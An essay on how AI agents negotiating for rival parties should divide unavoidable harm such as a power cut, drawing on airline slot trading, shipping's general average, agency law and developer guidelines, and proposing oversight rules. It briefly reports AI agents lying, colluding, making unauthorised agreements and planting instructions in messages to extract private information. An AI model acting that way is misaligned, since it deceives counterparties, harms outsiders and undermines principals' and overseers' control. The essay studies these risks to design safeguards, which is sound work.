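Kim and colleagues tested the idea only in simulation, applying two hypothetical disruptions to the 591 arrivals scheduled at San Francisco on August 20, 2026. In the mild one, capacity fell from 52 to 39 landings an hour for four hours. In the severe one, no flights could land for two hours, and capacity was then 26 landings an hour for another five. They compared current practice (ration-by-schedule followed by Compression) with four ways of handing out the initial credits.

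| | Current practice | Equal credits | Credits by delay costs | Credits by seats | Credits by flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild: total cost | $72,200 | $42,500 | $25,900 | $29,800 | $27,100 |
| Severe: total cost | $6.08 million | $5.00 million | $5.40 million | $5.35 million | $5.65 million |
| Severe: flights cancelled | 30 | 51 | 34 | 31 | 33 |
| Severe: passengers on cancelled flights | 4,000 | 6,600 | 3,300 | 2,700 | 4,100 |

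The mild disruption caused no cancellations. In the severe one, every version of the market cost less than current practice but led to more cancellations. Equal credits produced the lowest cost and by far the most cancellations.

That ranking depends on what a cancellation costs. The simulation counts only a refund of $305 per passenger and leaves out rebooking, stranded crews and damage to an airline's reputation. If the true cost were above about $720 per passenger, equal credits would do worse than current practice. The versions based on delay costs and seats would still do better than current practice, because they had lower delay costs and stranded fewer passengers.

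The simulated airlines also bid according to their modelled costs, so the results don't show what would happen if real airlines bid strategically. And the airlines would first have to agree on how to divide the credits, which is another dispute over who bears the loss. A small airline would probably argue for equal credits, and a large one for credits in proportion to flights.

### General average: sacrifice first, settle later

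Shipping divides some losses through payments, under a principle called general average that dates back to the ancient Mediterranean. If a ship is in danger and its master deliberately sacrifices something to save the rest, for example by throwing cargo overboard, everyone whose property survives helps pay for the loss. Modern shipping contracts usually adopt a standard version, the York-Antwerp Rules, so the parties have accepted the method before the ship sails.

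Each owner contributes in proportion to the value of its property at the end of the voyage. The owner of the sacrificed goods also contributes, in proportion to the compensation it receives, so it does no better than the others. Suppose a ship is worth $60 million and carries two cargoes worth $30 million and $10 million. The master throws the smaller cargo overboard and saves the rest. The loss is 10% of the total value, so the shipowner bears $6 million, the owner of the larger cargo $3 million, and the owner of the lost cargo $1 million.

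This is the proportional rule again, but here it divides only the cost of the sacrifice. The master still chooses what to sacrifice, and the rule makes that choice less biased. A master who works for the shipowner would otherwise prefer to lose cargo rather than damage the ship. Under general average, the shipowner pays 60% of the loss whatever the master sacrifices, so both the shipowner and the cargo owners benefit from the cheapest effective choice.

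The York-Antwerp Rules also discourage owners from understating the value of their goods. An owner who declares too low a value receives compensation based on that value if the master sacrifices the goods, but contributes on their real value if they survive. The owners contribute even if one of them caused the danger, and the others can bring a separate claim against that party.

North and South could use a similar rule. North would take the whole 60 MW cut, and the two regions would share its $120,000 cost in proportion to what each would lose under the fallback, which is $100,000 for North and $250,000 for South. North would bear about $34,300 and South would pay North the other $85,700, so neither region would profit from the emergency.

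But surveyors can inspect a ship and its cargo, while South could understate its cost per megawatt to lower its share of the bill. The penalty for low declarations would deter South only if there were a real chance that the operator would cut South instead and compensate it at the declared rate.

General average covers property. It has no price for a sailor's life, so it offers no help with harms that money shouldn't settle.

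### Rules made in advance and deals made in seconds

Airlines publish their schedules long before anyone can forecast the weather, and cargo owners sign contracts without knowing whose goods might go overboard. A party that doesn't know whether a rule for dividing losses will help or hurt it has less reason to fight over the rule. But the uncertainty is only partial. San Francisco had ground delay programs on 96 days in the nine months Jensen studied, so an airline with many flights there could expect to bear more than its share of the country's delays.

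Two AI agents that first meet during an emergency have lost this advantage. Each already knows which rule suits its principal.

Failed talks also harm airlines much less than they harm North and South, whose fallback lacks the protections airlines have. An airline that refuses every trade keeps the slot that ration-by-schedule gave it, and it can't threaten to close the airport.

Both systems also rely on someone with the authority to enforce the rules. The FAA can keep a plane on the ground, and a shipowner can refuse to release cargo until its owner provides security for its contribution. Utilities on one grid have an operator that could do the same, but agents acting for strangers may have no regulator or contract in common. For those agents, the airlines' experience is much weaker evidence that a rule would be followed.

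General average lets a ship's master act at once in an emergency because specialists work out who owes what afterward, which may take years. AI agents could likewise negotiate who pays after an operator has imposed the cut, as long as money can compensate for the harm.

Fast bargaining could also improve the trades that airlines already make under the current rules. Airlines can ask to swap slots one for one during a program, but Schummer and Vohra describe the process as unwieldy, partly because another airline has to be looking for a matching trade at the same time. Software agents could search for matches continuously, and if they found none, every flight would still have a landing slot.

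## What overseers should require

AI agents acting for strangers often lack the kind of enforceable rules that airlines and shipowners follow, so an overseer has to write them. The overseer can start from the duties of people who negotiate for others and from the guidelines that AI developers publish for their models, although neither was written for dividing losses.

### Duties that already exist

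Most of the duties in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which Liu turned into tests, protect the principal, but two other provisions matter to everyone else. An agent who wrongs an outsider is liable even if the principal ordered the act. An agent may also act for both sides of a deal, but only if it deals fairly with both and tells each that it also represents the other.

The 2006 Restatement of Agency treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not as an agent. The duties it sets for agents are therefore a model for how an AI agent should behave, while legal responsibility stays with people and companies. If North's agent lies, South's complaint is against North's utility.

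Lawyers also owe the other side some honesty. Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a "false statement of material fact or law" to a third person. According to the official comment, lawyers generally needn't volunteer facts that would help an opponent, and negotiators don't ordinarily treat estimates of value, or claims about what a client would settle for, as statements of material fact. South's lawyer could probably say "we won't pay more than $60,000" without breaking the rule, even if South would pay $100,000, but couldn't invent a hospital with no generator.

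Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is stricter. Under it, Claude should basically never lie to anyone or try to create a false impression, though it may decline to reveal things. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. A Claude agent for South should therefore refuse to name its limit rather than make one up.

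In October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its guidelines around five values, including harm minimization and honesty (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that minimizing harm includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences, and that care, another of the values, extends to the people an action affects. So South's patients should matter to North's agent. But these values don't settle how many extra megawatts North's agent should accept for their sake. Dividing unavoidable harm is nearly always difficult, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

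Developers know that the rules for negotiating agents are unfinished. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers fight for a client while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), a Swedish account of that report, says the company has considered having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and rules, much like a power of attorney. It is also weighing how often an agent should check with its principal, and how wary it can be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account, adds that Anthropic is studying norms for negotiations between models and declined to comment. Some wariness is justified, since in one of the 180,000 negotiations that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, an agent tried to extract private information by planting instructions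 in its messages.

Overseers should consider eight requirements for talks like North and South's. Principals can impose some of them on their own agents, but only someone with authority over both sides can impose the rest.

| Requirement | Who can impose it |
|---|---|
| A fallback fixed in advance | Operator or regulator |
| A written mandate | Principal; an operator can refuse to deal with agents that lack one |
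| No false statements about costs | Principal, or an operator or regulator with penalties |
| No threats of added harm | Operator or regulator |
| Auditable records | Principal for its own agent, operator for shared messages |
| Comparable agents for each side | Operator or regulator |
| A voice for outsiders | Operator or regulator |
| Human approval for irreversible injury | Operator or regulator; a principal for its own customers |

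### A fallback that no party can worsen

The operator should announce before any shortage how it will cut power if talks fail, and neither region should be able to change that plan later. Replacing the 50/50 fallback with the proportional cut of 40/20 would reduce the avoidable harm of failed talks from $230,000 to $60,000. It would also leave the regions less to bargain over, because it narrows the range of payments both would accept.

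The drawback is that the operator decides much of the split without knowing how much harm a lost megawatt does in either region. A tolerable fallback may also make both sides less willing to compromise. Talks would have to fail nearly four times as often to cancel the benefit. That is possible, but the risk seems worth taking because South would keep 30 MW in the worst case instead of nothing.

A power station may fail on the day, so the operator should set a formula in advance, as Texas does, and apply it to whatever shortage arises.

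### A written mandate

A mandate should set out what the agent may accept alone, what it must ask about, what it may disclose, and who will be available at any hour to answer its questions. The limits on binding steps should be enforced by software that the model can't override, because instructions alone aren't enough. When Liu gave one model a checklist of its duties, its rate of faithful success didn't change significantly, whereas a software check stopped nearly all its unauthorised agreements.

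But a utility can also use a mandate to push for a better deal, for example by ordering its agent to treat any cut above 20 MW as worse than no deal. If both utilities do this, the result is a blackout. An overseer can't stop a utility from wanting a good deal, but it can require that a person at each utility see the final offer before the fallback takes effect, with authority to accept anything better than the fallback. This review takes some time and requires someone on the night shift. If a shortage leaves no time for it, the agents shouldn't be negotiating.

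### Honest about costs, silent about limits

A public fallback undermines the compromise that Rule 4.1 suggests, in which agents tell the truth about costs but keep their limits private. Others can easily calculate an agent's limit from its costs and the fallback. If everyone knows that South will lose 20 MW without a deal, and South truthfully says that it loses $5,000 per megawatt, they can work out that it would pay up to $100,000.

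Overseers should forbid false statements without forcing agents to give exact figures. South's agent could truthfully say that losing a megawatt costs South more than $4,000, and North's that it costs North less than $3,000. These statements establish that North should take more of the cut, but they don't reveal either side's limit.

When agents negotiate how to divide harm, it seems better to forbid them from bluffing about their limits, even though lawyers are allowed to. If North believes an offer is final when it isn't, it may walk away from a deal that both sides wanted, and people would lose power as a result. An agent can keep its limit private by refusing to discuss it.

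An honest agent may do badly against one that lies, and some leading models lie often. Penalties deter lying only if auditors catch it often enough, and lies about the cost of an outage are hard to catch because that cost is partly guesswork. A ban on lying will therefore work much better for recorded facts, such as spoiled stock, than for estimates of lost business. Developers can help by training models not to lie, but a principal who wants its agent to lie can look for another model.

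### No threats of added harm

"Added harm" needs a definition, or every refusal will count as a threat. The simplest definition is any harm beyond what the fallback would cause. North may walk away, refuse to deal with South next winter, or point out that South's factories will close if the talks fail, but it must not threaten to keep its repair crews at home unless South pays more.

This definition still allows useful punishments for cheating, such as a lost deposit or an end to future deals. It is harder to apply when North threatens to withhold help it never owed. If North usually lends its crews but has no duty to, it can present the threat as a decision not to do a favour. The operator could avoid that argument by specifying in the fallback who repairs what.

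An operator could also make threats difficult to send. More than 150 organisations have adopted the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that it covers how messages travel but not whether the bargaining is fair or honest. They tested software that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before delivering it. If the operator's system accepted only offers in megawatts and dollars, an agent could not use it to send a threat about repair crews.

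In the trials, fixed message formats raised the rate of agreement to 100%, from 97% for one model and 93% for another. With 30 trials per condition, that is only one or two more agreements, though the formats at least did not reduce agreement. But they would shut out useful facts, such as which hospital has a failing generator, and the utilities' managers could still threaten each other by phone.

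### Records that somebody can check

A good price doesn't prove that an agent behaved well. Of the agreements in Liu's tests that breached a duty, 29% still gave the principal more than its minimum, so a manager who looked only at the result would have been satisfied. An overseer needs records of the mandate in force at the time, the messages, the approvals, and the model and instructions behind each agent. These records should also include any promises about later shortages, because agents that meet repeatedly may trade favours their principals never hear about. An operator could refuse to honour unrecorded promises.

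A leak of these files would be dangerous because South's log contains the limit its agent worked to hide, and North could use that limit throughout next winter. Each utility should keep its own agent's private log under seal, and the operator should routinely hold only the messages the two agents exchanged.

Overseers may also have far too much to read. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough, and that dealings between agents could outnumber all those that involve people. Software would then have to do most of the first reading, while people check complaints and a random sample.

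### Comparable agents for each side

In Anthropic's book market, agents with ruthless instructions did only 0.02 better, on a scale from 0 to 1, than agents told to make sure everyone got a book they liked. Colliander reports that moving from the company's cheapest model to a much stronger one improved results by about six times as much. An overseer who banned ruthless instructions but ignored the choice of model would miss most of the inequality.

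Anthropic's researchers compare this with the rules for human agents, such as licensing exams for brokers. They suggest that AI agents may also need certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. For a utility, that test could matter more than the agent's bargaining skill.

"Comparable" is hard to define, however, because general rankings predict bargaining results so poorly. Holding back the stronger agent could also prevent anyone from finding the least harmful plan. A minimum standard for agents is more sensible than a maximum. The operator could test agents on past shortages and offer a good one free to any region that wants it, as long as the region, rather than the operator, controls the agent's mandate and secrets.

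The fixed fallback already gives a principal with a worse agent some protection, because it shrinks the range of acceptable payments, and so the most that a better agent can take, from $230,000 to $60,000.

### People outside the talks

Suppose that cutting North by more than 45 MW stops the pumping station and costs the third town $90,000. North and South still prefer the 60/0 plan, which costs them $120,000 together, to a 45/15 split, which costs them $165,000. They save $45,000, and the town loses $90,000. The agents can agree to this plan without lying, breaking their mandates or betraying their principals.

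*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) lists miscoordination, conflict, and collusion as ways that markets run by agents can fail. For agents that license creative work, it proposes three layers of supervision: legal rules, technical controls, and oversight of the market as a whole. The danger of collusion isn't purely theoretical, since it occurred in Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude agents.

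The town should not get a veto if its loss is small and purely financial. If it stood to lose $10,000, the 60/0 plan would be worth carrying out, but a town with a veto could demand nearly $45,000 for its consent. A right to full compensation works better, because North and South would pay the $10,000 and go ahead, but would choose to stop at 45 MW if they owed $90,000. When the loss is drinking water for a hospital, the operator should put the pumping station off limits.

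Giving the town its own agent is attractive but unproven. Albayaydh and Zhao also tried a fair-division task with three parties, but only 4.2% of the trials succeeded, too few to produce usable results. Almost any deal affects someone outside it. The agents could list the outsiders they expect to harm, and the operator could check the list against its own map of the grid, but neither step would identify everyone harmed.

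The principals can't be responsible for this protection, because they profit from its absence.

### Human approval for irreversible injury

No agent should be able to agree on its own to something that foreseeably kills or permanently injures people. Money can't undo those harms, and somebody has to be answerable for the decision.

It is less obvious whose approval should count, but North's manager shouldn't be able to approve a deal that could kill someone in South. That decision belongs to someone responsible for the people at risk, such as the operator's duty officer, with advice from the hospital. That person may be asleep or may approve whatever appears on the screen, and waiting for an answer can also kill people. It is better to list in advance the customers that no deal may cut off, and to send only unlisted cases to a human. If nobody answers in time, the listed customers stay connected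 and the cut falls elsewhere.

Suppose again that South's hospitals and water pumps need 20 MW. Agents could then agree to any cut of up to 30 MW for South without asking anyone, provided that South's utility can keep those 20 MW flowing to the hospitals and pumps. The original fallback would break this rule even before negotiations began, because it blacks out South completely.

### Loyal agents or a single mediator

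These rules are a lot of trouble just to let two agents negotiate, when a single mediator could pick a plan for both regions, as the coordinators did in the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues.

But rivals would still have to trust the mediator and agree on how much weight it gives each of them. If it makes a mistake or someone tampers with it, neither region has its own agent to notice. A utility that doesn't trust the mediator will also give it less information.

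A third possibility is to leave each party with its own agent but have a mediator influence which agents the parties choose. Madmon and Tennenholtz argue for this in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*. They treat the choice of agent as a game in itself, because the best agent to send depends on which agent the other side sends.

In the first example, two parties negotiate a contract. Each can use a strong or a cheap model, and the second can add a tool that looks up market prices, which gives it more bargaining power. Each party does best for itself by choosing the cheap model, and the second also adds the tool, so each gets a payoff of 3.90. With strong models and no tool, they would have got 3.91 and 4.23. If a platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, and their payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party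 is slightly worse off.

Fines can be a gentler alternative to bans, and sometimes nobody has to pay them. Against an ordinary agent, an agent ordered to hold out for a 15 MW cut saves North $30,000 or South $75,000. Fines slightly above those amounts would make an ordinary agent each region's better choice whatever the other did, so neither would incur one. An order to hold out works only if the other side can see it, which makes the fines easier to enforce.

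Madmon and Tennenholtz also used data from bargaining games between 13 language models. Limiting both parties to one developer's models raised their combined payoff by about 11%, but only after the researchers also excluded one outdated model. With that model available, the parties could settle into a worse result than with no limit. Recommending pairs of models, and giving vouchers to parties that followed the advice, raised the combined payoff by about 30%, with vouchers costing a tenth of the original total. The models are old and were dividing gains, so these percentages are weak evidence about dividing a power cut, but the results do show that a poorly chosen restriction can make the outcome worse.

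The paper concedes that markets may correct themselves, and that mediation can take from one party to help another or hurt companies outside the deal. The mediator may also have a commercial interest in the outcome. A platform that limits everyone to its own models can easily claim that this improves social welfare.

When the principals are rivals, loyal agents negotiating within rules seem the better default, with a mediator in a smaller role. The mediator could take sealed cost figures from both agents and propose a plan and a price, which either side could refuse in favour of the fallback. Some worthwhile deals would still fail, but neither utility would have to trust the mediator to do more than make a proposal.

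### North and South under the new rules

The table compares two deals for the case where a cut of more than 45 MW to North would harm the town. One splits the gains equally under the original rules, and the other meets the requirements.

| | Original rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cut if talks fail, North / South | 50 / 50 MW | 40 / 20 MW |
| Agreed cut, North / South | 60 / 0 MW | 45 / 15 MW |
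| South pays North | $135,000 | $17,500 |
| North's final position | $15,000 gain | $72,500 loss |
| South's final position | $135,000 loss | $92,500 loss |
| Town's final position | $90,000 loss | No loss |
| Total loss | $210,000 | $165,000 |

Under the new rules, North takes 5 MW more than in the fallback, and South pays it $3,500 per extra megawatt, halfway between their costs. North's mandate might let its agent accept anything above $3,000 per megawatt, and South's might let its agent pay up to $4,000, so neither agent would have to wake anyone for approval. South's hospitals keep their power whether or not the agents agree.

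North is $87,500 worse off than under the original rules and would surely oppose the change. Its objection isn't strong, because its earlier profit depended on South's fear of a blackout and on damage to a town that had no say. But with North opposed, the two utilities won't adopt the new rules by a vote, so the operator or a regulator has to impose them, preferably well before a shortage.

When the principals are strangers and no operator oversees both agents, only some of these requirements can be met. Each principal can write a mandate, keep records, forbid its own agent to lie or make threats, and insist on approving anything that could injure someone. The two principals can also agree on a fallback by contract if they foresee the problem. The town would have to hope that one of the agents follows its developer's guidelines and objects, or sue afterwards.
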